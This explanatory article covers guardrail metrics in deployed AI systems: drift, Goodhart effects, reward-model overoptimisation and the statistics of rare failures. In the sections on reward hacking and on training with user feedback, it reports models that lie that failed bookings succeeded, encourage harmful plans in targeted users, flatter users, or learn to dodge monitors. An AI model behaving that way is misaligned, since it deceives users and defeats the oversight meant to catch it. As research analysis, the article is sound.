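# Guardrail metrics in deployed AI systems: how they are tracked, re-tuned and kept from drifting

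## What a guardrail metric is and what can make it move

A guardrail metric is a number that has to stay within a limit while a team tries to improve something else. A search company that wants more clicks on its results page will also track how long the page takes to load, and will hold back a change that makes the page much slower, however many clicks it brings. A company that wants its chatbot to give more helpful answers will track how often the chatbot gives harmful ones.

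People who run online experiments used the term "guardrail metric" well before today's chatbots. In these experiments, also called A/B tests, a company splits its users at random between the existing product and a changed version, and compares the two groups. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Dirty Dozen*, sort Microsoft's metrics by role. An overall evaluation criterion decides whether the change succeeded, and data-quality metrics show whether the experiment ran properly. Guardrail metrics don't clearly indicate success, but the team does not want to harm them significantly. The paper's example is page load time. Almost any new feature increases it slightly, so Microsoft expects small increases and generally refuses large ones. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which describes practice at the music service Spotify, defines a guardrail metric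 as one that must not get worse by more than a set threshold. The matching statistical test checks whether the data rule out a decline larger than that threshold.

Kohavi, Tang and Xu use the term more widely in their A/B testing textbook, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*. Their chapter *Sample Ratio Mismatch and Other Trust-Related Guardrail Metrics* (2020) describes guardrail metrics as alerting experimenters to violated assumptions. It divides them into organisational guardrails, which protect the business, and trust-related guardrails, which protect the experiment, for instance by revealing that the random split produced groups of the wrong size. Dmitriev and colleagues would class that last check as a data quality metric, so whether a number is called a guardrail metric can depend on the company.

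In AI products the guardrail metrics are mostly rates, and many come in pairs where improving one can worsen the other. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the August 2025 safety documentation for a language model, reports the share of rule-breaking requests that the model handled harmlessly (98.76%, against 97.27% for its predecessor) and, separately, the share of harmless requests that it refused. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity-related coding tasks in 2026, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Other common guardrail metrics are the share of requests that a product blocks or passes to a different model, and latency, the delay before a user gets an answer.

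### The guardrail and the number about it

In AI, unlike in A/B testing, "guardrail" is also the name of a component. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test suite for AI agents in companies, treats a guardrail as a function that takes an agent's proposed action and its context and returns one of four decisions: allow, block, rewrite or escalate. A guardrail metric summarizes many such decisions or measures what still goes wrong after them. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) lists typical ones: the share of deliberately injected unsafe actions that the guardrail blocks, the share of harmless calls that it denies, and the delay on the slowest few percent of calls.

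A guardrail's block rate, the share of requests it blocks, is easy to collect from its log but also easy to misread. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that the block rate doesn't estimate either the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged) or the miss rate (the share of harmful items let through). A filter that blocks 2% of requests could be catching all the harmful requests and nothing else, or there could be almost no harmful requests and nearly every block could be a mistake. A team needs items with known labels to tell which is true.

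An apparent improvement in a guardrail metric calls for the same caution. Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that, in its own testing, a retrained filter cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%. That figure measures how often the guardrail acts. Whether it still acts when it should has to be measured separately, and Anthropic described that result in words, saying that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful content and on research that could serve harmful ends.

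### One metric taken apart

One guardrail metric is the weekly rate of harmful answers in a chat product. In an invented example, the team finds 40 per 100,000 in an ordinary week. That number depends on seven choices.

| Part | Choice in the example |
|---|---|
| Population | All answers to private users in the past week; business accounts do not count |
| Sampling | 100,000 answers, each with the same chance of selection |
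| Detector | A judge: a language model that scores each answer against written criteria |
| Threshold | A score of 0.8 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, counts as harmful |
| Aggregation | Flagged answers divided by sampled answers |
| Limit | 60 per 100,000 |
| Action | The safety team investigates and holds new releases until it has an explanation |

Real metrics have the same parts, and the first three already limit what the number can mean. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5-series models misbehave in ChatGPT. Their population is the traffic of users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, API use, the coding product Codex and any conversation with a file attached. They sample user turns uniformly, so a person who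 writes a hundred messages counts a hundred times as much as a person who writes one. The detector is another GPT-5 model with a fixed grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and it labels only the last answer in each sampled conversation. Williams and colleagues describe their rates as outputs of these procedures, which may be imperfect, and as most representative of the filtered traffic. A firm whose staff upload documents all day could not use these rates to estimate its own risk.

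Uniform sampling matters because many published safety figures lack it. OpenAI built the test prompts for its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* around cases that its existing models handled badly, and noted that the resulting error rates do not represent average production traffic. A 10% failure rate on such a set may correspond to a very small or a sizeable rate among ordinary users, and the test set alone is not enough to determine which.

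A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort items into classes. It typically gives each item a score that rises with the estimated likelihood of harm. The threshold is the score above which an item is flagged. Lowering it catches more of the harmful items but also flags more of the harmless ones.

According to OpenAI's guide to its moderation models, which developers use to screen text and images, the models return both a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm and a yes-or-no flag. A developer can accept the flag or set its own cut-off for the scores. The right cut-off depends on whether it is worse to block harmless content or to let harmful content through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin,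 and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that more legitimate users would have requests blocked.

The way a metric is aggregated can reverse the conclusion drawn from it. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on the MSN home page in which a block of links on one topic moved from near the bottom of the page to a higher position, and the click rate on the block fell by 40%. Clicks had risen by 74%, but the number of times users saw the links had risen by 200%, so the ratio fell. The harmful-answer rate can mislead in the same way. If the chat product starts to break each long answer into three short messages, and the harmful passage sits in one of them, the rate drops from 40 to about 13 per 100,000 without any change in what users read. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore recommend showing the two counts beside every ratio.

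The choice of summary statistic matters for latency too. In a load test in *Persona Guardrail*, the filter answered 90% of calls within its 100-millisecond target at every load tested, but the slowest 1% of calls exceeded the target at 30 requests per second. Whether the filter passes at that load depends on which percentile the limit uses.

Someone also has to be responsible for the limit. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026), on launches that seem to change nothing, proposes a central board that sets both the acceptable loss and the point at which a launch stops, so that teams cannot bargain over them case by case. Crossing a limit often doesn't block a change automatically. In *AgentX* (2026), where AI agents propose and test changes to a recommender system, a change that crosses a limit goes to a human reviewer and can still go ahead if its benefit is large enough.

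### Four ways the number can move

Suppose the next week's figure is 80. Any sampled count varies a little by chance, but a jump from 40 to 80 is too large to explain that way. Suppose also that all the flagged answers come from conversations on sensitive topics, such as weapons or self-harm. These conversations normally supply 1,000 of the 100,000 sampled answers, and the judge normally flags 40 of those 1,000, or 4%. At least four events could produce the new figure.

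The count may rise because the users have changed. If sensitive conversations double from 1,000 to 2,000 after a widely reported news event, and the judge still flags 4% of them, the count rises from 40 to 80. This is traffic drift, because the product still answers any given question exactly as it did last week. OpenAI raised the same problem when it tested newer models on WildChat, a public collection of older chatbot conversations. It cautioned that old conversations may not bring out the same failures, or failure rates, as current traffic.

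Or the product may have changed, which is system drift. For example, engineers might shorten the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, and the model might then give harmful answers to 8% of the 1,000 sensitive questions. This is plausible because Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its claude.ai chat service made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did without a system prompt.

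In a third version of the week, which illustrates instrument drift, users and product are unchanged, but the company that supplies the judge has updated it. The new judge flags the same 40 answers and also 40 polite refusals that mention the dangerous thing they decline to explain. According to OpenAI's moderation guide, a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and policies that rely on the model's scores may need recalibration because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. In 2024, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a replacement detector that was more accurate, especially outside English, and whose scores were calibrated to reflect the likelihood of a match. A team that kept its cut-off at 0.8 through that change could not be sure that 0.8 still meant the same thing.

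Finally, the team may have broadened its definition of harm. If it adds answers that encourage emotional dependence on the chatbot, 40 answers that were acceptable last week may count as failures this week. Such a definition change can be entirely right. OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance in its GPT-5 addendum and noted that they might evolve. The change becomes a problem when the chart continues the old line with the new figures and doesn't mark where the definition changed.

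Standards can also change without anyone deciding to change them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) assumes that a judge that agrees with human raters at launch will drift away from them, partly because the content changes and partly because people's idea of good quality does. Its remedy is to give human raters a fresh sample every week.

The dashboard shows 80 in each of these cases, because the metric is the number of flags divided by the number of answers and doesn't record why an answer was flagged. Depending on the cause, the right response could be more protection on one topic, a return to the old system prompt, a repair of the judge, or a note on the chart. According to *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a team that confuses a worse product with a changed judge may withdraw a healthy release or dismiss a real deterioration as "just the judge".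 Two changes can also cancel out. If the product gets worse in the same week that the judge gets more lenient, the figure stays at 40, so nobody investigates.

To find out why a guardrail metric moved, the team has to hold some of the possible causes fixed, because measuring the metric more often does not separate them. The team can first have the judge rescore last month's stored answers. Any change in the scores beyond the judge's ordinary run-to-run variation must come from the judge. The team can then run last month's questions through the current product, which rules out changes in traffic, but the result can be interpreted only if the judge passed the first check. If the metric's definition has changed, the team needs to score one set of answers under both definitions.

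Williams and colleagues used this logic to find out why some of their forecasts of misbehaviour missed. They kept the model and the simulated environment fixed, changed only the set of conversations, and found that shifts in the conversations explained less of the largest errors than mismatches between the simulated environment and the real one did. Few teams have such routines to copy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists drift detection among the open problems and describes methods and even vocabulary as being at an early stage. The report comes from the US standards institute NIST and is based on three workshops and 87 papers.

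### Watching, gating and training

How much damage a flawed metric does depends on how the team uses it. The damage is smallest when the team only monitors the weekly rate and investigates when it crosses the limit. A detector that misses some type of harm will miss it every week, but the product won't change as a result.

A team can also use the metric more strictly, as a release condition, or gate. It then releases a new version only if that version does not raise the harmful-answer rate by more than an agreed amount, called the non-inferiority margin. Williams and colleagues apply the same measuring procedure to simulated conversations before release and to real ones afterwards, so they can check whether a prediction made at the gate was wrong. If a team tries twenty versions and ships one that passes the gate, this selection favours good versions, but also versions whose faults the detector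 happens to miss.

Training on a metric is the strongest way to use it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, a scoring program gives it a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely. Over many repetitions, the model learns whatever behaviour raises the reward, including behaviour its designers never wanted. Researchers call this unwanted outcome reward hacking, and Williams and colleagues report a new form of it, "calculator hacking", in GPT-5.1.

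If the judge used to measure the weekly rate also supplies the training reward, training does not penalize the harmful answers it misses. The rate can then fall without any reduction in harm, an example of Goodhart's law. The judge is also no longer an independent check, so the team needs another detector to find out whether the training worked.

### Kinds of evidence

Kohavi and colleagues borrow a ranking of evidence from medicine. Case studies and expert opinion are at the bottom, observational studies are above them, and randomised experiments and systematic reviews of them are at the top. The ranking concerns evidence about cause and effect, but a team using guardrail metrics also needs to know whether its detector is right.

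Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions about an imperfect measure under optimisation pressure, but not whether a particular product meets those assumptions. A team can use statistical results to work out how many answers it must sample to notice a doubling in the metric, and how often to expect false alarms. A randomised test on users can show that a change to the product caused the metric to move, because both groups are measured in the same week, with the same detector and definition. The test does not reveal the detector's errors, because they affect both groups.

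Controlled tests of drifting judges address that gap, because the experimenter changes the judge on purpose and so knows the correct diagnosis in advance. These tests are further from real use, however. Li, for example, worked with two existing datasets. Measurements on live traffic are more realistic, but they usually come from a company that grades its own product with its own detector on data that outsiders cannot see. Case reports of releases that went wrong can prove that a certain failure is possible and trace how it got past the metrics. They don't show how often the metrics worked, because a release that a team stopped rarely leaves a public record.

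## Theory and experiments on optimising a metric

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them as instruments of control. Goodhart's law is usually quoted in a later, shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a more precise account. When people can't observe their goal directly, they steer by a metric that usually moves with it, and a Goodhart effect occurs when optimising the metric makes that relationship collapse. For a guardrail metric, the goal is a low true rate of harm, and the metric is the rate that the detector finds.

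### Four ways to lose the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, which often occur together. One of them, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise. If a team measures the harmful-answer rate of many candidate releases and ships the one with the lowest figure, that release is probably better than average, but its measurement was probably also lucky, so its true rate will tend to be higher than the measured one. This happens with every inexact metric.

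In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a metric to values nobody has seen before, where its old relationship to the goal may not hold. In ordinary traffic, an answer that contains a safety warning is usually less harmful than one that doesn't, and a judge may have learned to score warnings favourably. A model trained against that judge could start to write five warnings and then give the dangerous instructions anyway, which answers hardly ever did when the team checked the judge. A measuring instrument can also fail outside a certain range. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance. A judge that reads only the first 2,000 words of an answer has the same defect, which nobody will notice until the answers get longer.

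Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the metric without affecting the goal. Suppose a team estimates how often its filter blocks harmless requests by counting users' appeals. The count is a reasonable proxy while the appeal button stays where it is, but if the team moves the button into a submenu, appeals may fall by half even though the filter still blocks the same requests.

The fourth variant, adversarial Goodhart, requires a second party with different aims. People who want to misuse a chatbot learn which phrasings its filter catches and reword their requests, so the share of flagged requests falls while the attempts continue. A product team whose bonus depends on a low block rate may also game the metric by relabelling some blocks as "redirects". Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story, possibly apocryphal, of British authorities in colonial India who paid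 for dead cobras and found that people had begun to breed them.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique, questions whether the taxonomy should include the regressional variant, because any imperfect measure leaves some error and the critique's author associates Goodhart's name with things going wrong unexpectedly. But it grants that two highly correlated quantities can diverge at the extremes more than people expect. For a team with a guardrail metric, regressional error deserves its own category because the team can calculate it in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, considers regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat. It considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the range of past observations.

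### The best of a hundred candidates

Let V be the amount by which a candidate release is truly better than average, and M the amount by which it measures better, so that M = V + noise. Assume that V and the noise are independent and follow the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero. V and the noise are then interchangeable in the sum, so for any given M, each accounts for half of it on average. The expected value of V given M is therefore M/2. If a candidate measures 10 points better than average, its expected true advantage is 5 points.

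When V and the noise have different variances, the real share is the variance of V divided by the sum of the two variances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this general formula, which gives one half when the variances are equal.

Suppose a team builds 100 candidate releases whose true rates of harmful answers average 40 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 5. The team samples about 160,000 answers from each candidate, which adds sampling error with a standard deviation of roughly 5. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.07. The lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the candidate with the lowest measured rate will show about 40 − 2.51 × 7.07 = 22.3. Only half of that improvement is real, so its true rate is about 31.1. If the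 limit is 30 and the team ships this candidate, the release probably exceeds the limit even though its measured rate was well below it.

| Candidates tried | Measured rate of the winner | True rate of the winner | True rate of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 29.1 | 34.6 | 32.3 |
| 100 | 22.3 | 31.1 | 27.5 |
| 1,000 | 17.1 | 28.5 | 23.8 |

The table gives expected values per 100,000 answers. The gap between the second and third columns grows as the team searches more widely, but the true rate keeps falling. Under these assumptions, a wider search makes the team too optimistic but never does harm.

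A team that knows the two spreads can correct for this by moving the winner's figure halfway back to the average. It can also sample another 160,000 answers from the winner, because luck in the first sample won't carry over to the second. But a fresh sample removes only sampling luck. If the judge underrates harm in the winner's style of writing, it will do so again, and the team needs human labels or a different detector to discover the error.

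The most important assumption is that the noise is normal, which makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same model, M equals goal plus error, with other distributions. With normal errors, they find only a very weak Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal. The metric and the goal then become negatively correlated among the highest values of the metric, so a higher score in that range tends to mean a lower value of the goal.

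A bug in the judge can produce a similar effect. Suppose one candidate in fifty formats its answers in a way that the judge misreads, which lowers its measured rate by 30 per 100,000 regardless of its true rate. If two of the 100 candidates have this format, the winner will almost certainly be one of them. Its measured rate will be about 6 and its true rate about 38, hardly better than that of a candidate picked at random. A team that tried only ten candidates would have about an 80% chance of avoiding the bug, in which case its winner would have a true rate of 34.6.

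### How a limit becomes a target

The same problems can affect a guardrail metric, even though it sets a limit rather than a score to maximise. A team whose release fails the gate will usually change the model and run the test again. If the team repeats this until the model passes, it is optimising for the test, even if no one on the team would call it that.

Suppose a release passes a fixed test of 500 prompts if it fails at most 10 of them, or 2%. A model with a true failure rate of 3% will fail about 15 prompts on average, and has an 11% chance of passing. If the team makes ten revisions that change which prompts fail but leave the true rate at 3%, and the ten results are independent, the chance that at least one revision passes is 70%. Results on the same prompts are correlated, so the actual chance is somewhat lower. But if the team reads the 15 failed answers and patches exactly those,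 the model can pass with no failures and still fail about 3% of the prompts that aren't in the test.

Statisticians call this the problem of the reused holdout set. A holdout set is data that an analyst keeps aside to check a finished model. The usual statistical guarantee assumes that the analyst chose the model before looking at the holdout. After the first look, every new model depends on the previous models' results on the holdout, so the holdout slowly turns into training data.

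Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a remedy called Thresholdout. The analyst may study the training set freely but never sees the holdout, and sends every question about it to a program that computes the answer on both sets. If the two answers agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training-set answer, and the analyst learns only that the holdout agrees. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer plus random noise and subtracts one from a fixed budget of such disclosures. The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that changing any single item in the holdout would barely change the probability of any answer, so the analyst can't use the answers to tailor a model to individual items. One holdout set can therefore answer a great many questions, provided that few of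 them uncover overfitting.

A team could build a release gate on this plan, with development prompts that engineers read and sealed prompts hidden from them. With a threshold of one percentage point, if the model fails 1.5% of the development prompts and 1.8% of the sealed ones, the gate returns 1.5%. If the engineers' patches have cut the development rate to 0.2% but the sealed rate is 3%, the gate returns a value near the sealed rate, such as 3.1%, and uses up part of the budget. Once the budget is gone, the team has to write new prompts.

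The sealed set must be large enough to keep the noise small compared with the limit, which takes a great many prompts when failures are rare. The guarantee covers only the population the sealed prompts came from. If a detector misses a kind of failure, it will miss it on both sets, so the gate can't expose the problem. A less demanding but cruder rule is to draw fresh prompts for every attempt and record how many attempts each release needed.

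### Training against a reward model

Training a model on a metric optimises that metric much harder than using it as a gate, which only selects among finished models. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect with models of the GPT-3 generation. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then optimise a chatbot for the reward model's score.

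Testing whether people preferred the optimised chatbot would have required new human ratings at every stage, which was too expensive. The researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth of them for validation, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised language models, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

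They optimised by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept, and by reinforcement learning, in which training changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the optimised model gives every answer with the same probability as the original and grows as the two diverge. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 when n is 100.

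The proxy score went up throughout. The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of KL and R for the gain in gold score, these formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the true score improves at the start and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Under the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then found that it held up to n = 60,000. This makes it more credible than one fitted after seeing all the data. They add that the reinforcement-learning formula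 probably fails very close to the starting point.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a proxy was barely better than chance. Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its original version, but in these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early, with no measurable gain in true score at a given distance from the original. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

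They also connect the curves to the four variants. If only regressional error were at work, the true score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but would never fall. It did fall, which they attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the optimised answers moved away from the proxy's training data. Retraining the proxy on fresh labels should counter this. If developers do so k times during optimisation, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. The paper doesn't test this prediction, which assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round.

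It is uncertain how much of this carries over to present systems. A gold reward model isn't a person, and its errors may resemble those of proxies built in the same way. The paper also leaves out adversarial Goodhart, because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. It cautions that the curves may not hold for models that can.

Later work has mostly extended the result. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the true score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the evidence that the true score rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the curve's exact shape. Overoptimisation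 therefore occurs even without a separate reward model, and correcting for overlong answers, a familiar symptom, didn't eliminate it.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In its model, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A team with few comparisons should stop early, since optimising beyond the point where the KL budget equals that logarithm risks fitting the proxy's mistakes.

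They tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, while the square root of the number itself explained 80.3%. The logarithm without the square root explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than the version with it when labels were noisy, so it is less certain that the square root belongs in the formula. Either way the returns are low. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. They again simulated the preferences, and they reweighted or selected existing answers without training a model on the reward.

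### Training on user feedback

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are an attractive reward for training because they are free, plentiful and close to what a company wants. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model answered, the simulated users rated the conversations, and training made well-rated behaviour more likely. The 128,000 starting situations covered therapy-like talks, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions.

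Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In the therapy-like conversations, some users wanted support for drug use or violence and rewarded the model for giving it, so the model learned to encourage them.

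Not all users would realistically reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with the other 98%. Most of the descriptions hinted that these users were gullible, which made them easier to recognise, but the effect persisted without the hint.

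Standard safety tests mostly did not detect the harmful behaviour. On public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them), the trained models often scored no worse than the original. In the 2% experiment there was no difference. This is expected of an average, because a model that harms every one of the 2% and nobody else has an overall harm rate of 2%, and a rate of zero on test prompts that contain no such users. To detect the harm, a team has to break the metric down by type of user, or inspect answers to the kind of conversations used in training, which only the developer can do.

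The researchers tried two remedies. First they mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy-like conversations but improved the benchmark scores, so a team relying on the benchmarks would have seen progress. Then they had a judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training, which often helped. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, a form of deception the judge was worse at recognising.

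Williams, Carroll and colleagues found similar effects in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Their experiment involved no real users, and they acknowledge that the feedback in the risky-advice setting is unrealistic. The results show that such training can produce targeted harm that public tests miss, but not how often this happens in products. The models are also now several generations old.

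A later paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), reports that training for a warmer tone raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. Here too, training for a target that didn't include accuracy made the models less accurate.

OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, but researchers still disagree about how much sycophancy comes from optimising for people's approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at every published training stage of three open model families. On all three benchmarks, sycophancy after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, was at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised it in four of nine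 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

The model families differed, however. In OLMo 3, sycophancy rose on all three benchmarks between fine-tuning and the final model, by up to 13.9 points. Yang and colleagues also studied conventional preference data, so their result doesn't contradict an experiment in which the model repeatedly learned from its own users' ratings. The result does mean a team should measure a failure before optimising, because otherwise it may blame the reward for something the model had already learned from its examples.

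### Keeping the monitor out of training

The booking experiment is an example of a more general problem. Training against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to avoid what the monitor detects while keeping the underlying behaviour. The usual remedy is to use one detector or set of prompts for the training reward and another for the guardrail metric.

Using two separate programs is not enough to keep the training and monitoring signals apart. If both programs come from the same model or follow the same list of failure types, they will probably share blind spots. The monitoring signal can also enter training through people. If engineers adjust the training data until the monitor stops flagging a problem, they have optimised against the monitor by hand, as the team in the earlier example did with its 500 prompts. It is safer to treat the flag as a reason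 to look for the cause, and to check the repair with a measurement that was not used to find it.

OpenAI applies this separation to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitors check it for signs of misbehaviour that the answer may not reveal. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that it does not give its automated graders the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. The model therefore earns no direct reward for reasoning that looks harmless. The separation isn't complete, since rewarding answers can still change the reasoning that leads to them.

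Companies can break such a rule by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses a case in which graders read the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI argued that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

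A team can check whether a monitor is still informative and treat the result as a guardrail metric. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines "monitorability" as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not appear to reduce it meaningfully. OpenAI has since published many of the tests and added results for older models, back to o3, to their documentation, so the measure can be followed from one model to the next. Scale and training methods change, so a good result for one generation may not hold for the next.

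### When optimisation stops helping

In most of these studies, optimisation helped before it did harm. Selecting the best of 100 noisy candidates lowered the true rate in the invented example from 40 to 31. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so a developer who did not optimise at all would have missed the initial gain. A team that never acts on its guardrail metrics has little reason to collect them, and moderate optimisation of a good proxy usually helps.

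How far a team can optimise against a detector before the benefit ends depends largely on the detector's errors. Small, independent errors make the results disappointing but still positive. The more serious problems come from rare, very large errors, because a strong enough search will find them, and from errors that the model or its users can cause. A judge's agreement with human raters on last year's answers is also no evidence that it is accurate on kinds of answers that last year's model never wrote. A team can optimise further when the detector is based on more human labels and the labelled answers are closer to the current model's.

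None of these quantities appears on a dashboard, so the practical test is to track a second measure that isn't used in training. Suppose that over two rounds of training the judge's rate falls from 40 to 30 and then to 20 per 100,000, while human raters who label the new answers find 40, then 33, then 35. The first round helped, but the second made the product slightly worse even though the judge's rate showed its largest relative improvement. The team should keep the version from the first round. With failures this rare, though, the raters would have to label millions of answers from each version to tell 33 from 35.

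## The statistics of tracking a rare failure rate

Rare failures are hard to count because a detector's mistakes on harmless items can outnumber the failures it finds. Suppose a chat service receives 1,000,000 messages in a week and 100 of them are harmful, a prevalence of 0.01%. Its detector catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It therefore flags 90 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones, or about 1,090 in all. About one flag in twelve is correct, and the share of messages flagged, 0.109%, is about eleven times the true prevalence.

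The flagged rate also barely responds to changes in harm or in the detector's accuracy. If the number of harmful messages doubles to 200, the flags rise from 1,090 to about 1,180, an increase of 8%. If the detector starts catching only 45% of harmful messages, the flags fall by 4%. A team could overlook either change on a chart.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a daily measurement system at the image-sharing site Pinterest. It estimates what share of views go to content that breaks a given policy, and a language model labels the sampled items. With θ for the true prevalence, r for the share of violations the labeller catches and f for its false-positive rate, the expected measured rate is:

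measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

When violations are rare, the false positive rate f matters far more than recall r. A labeller that misses 10% of violations lowers the measured rate by at most 10%, while false positives can raise it to several times the true rate. Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompt to minimise false positives while keeping r above a minimum. Dobi and colleagues add that most wrongly flagged items come close to violating the policy, so an inflated rate may still reflect worse material.

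### Correcting for known errors

If a team knows r and f, it can solve that equation for θ. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the result in 1978, for screening tests in medicine:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

In the chat example, 0.109% minus 0.1% leaves 0.009%, and dividing by 0.899 gives the true prevalence of 0.01%.

Suppose the detector's supplier updates it, and the false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.12%. Nobody notices, because that is only two more mistakes per 10,000 harmless messages. The detector now flags about 1,290 messages. The team still subtracts 0.1% for false positives, so its corrected estimate more than triples to 0.032%, even though the true rate of harmful messages hasn't changed.

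| What happened | False-positive rate | Messages flagged | Corrected estimate | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 0.10% | 1,090 | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| Detector flags more harmless messages | 0.12% | 1,290 | 0.032% | 0.010% |
| Detector flags fewer harmless messages | 0.08% | 890 | −0.012% | 0.010% |
| Harm really does triple | 0.10% | 1,290 | 0.032% | 0.032% |

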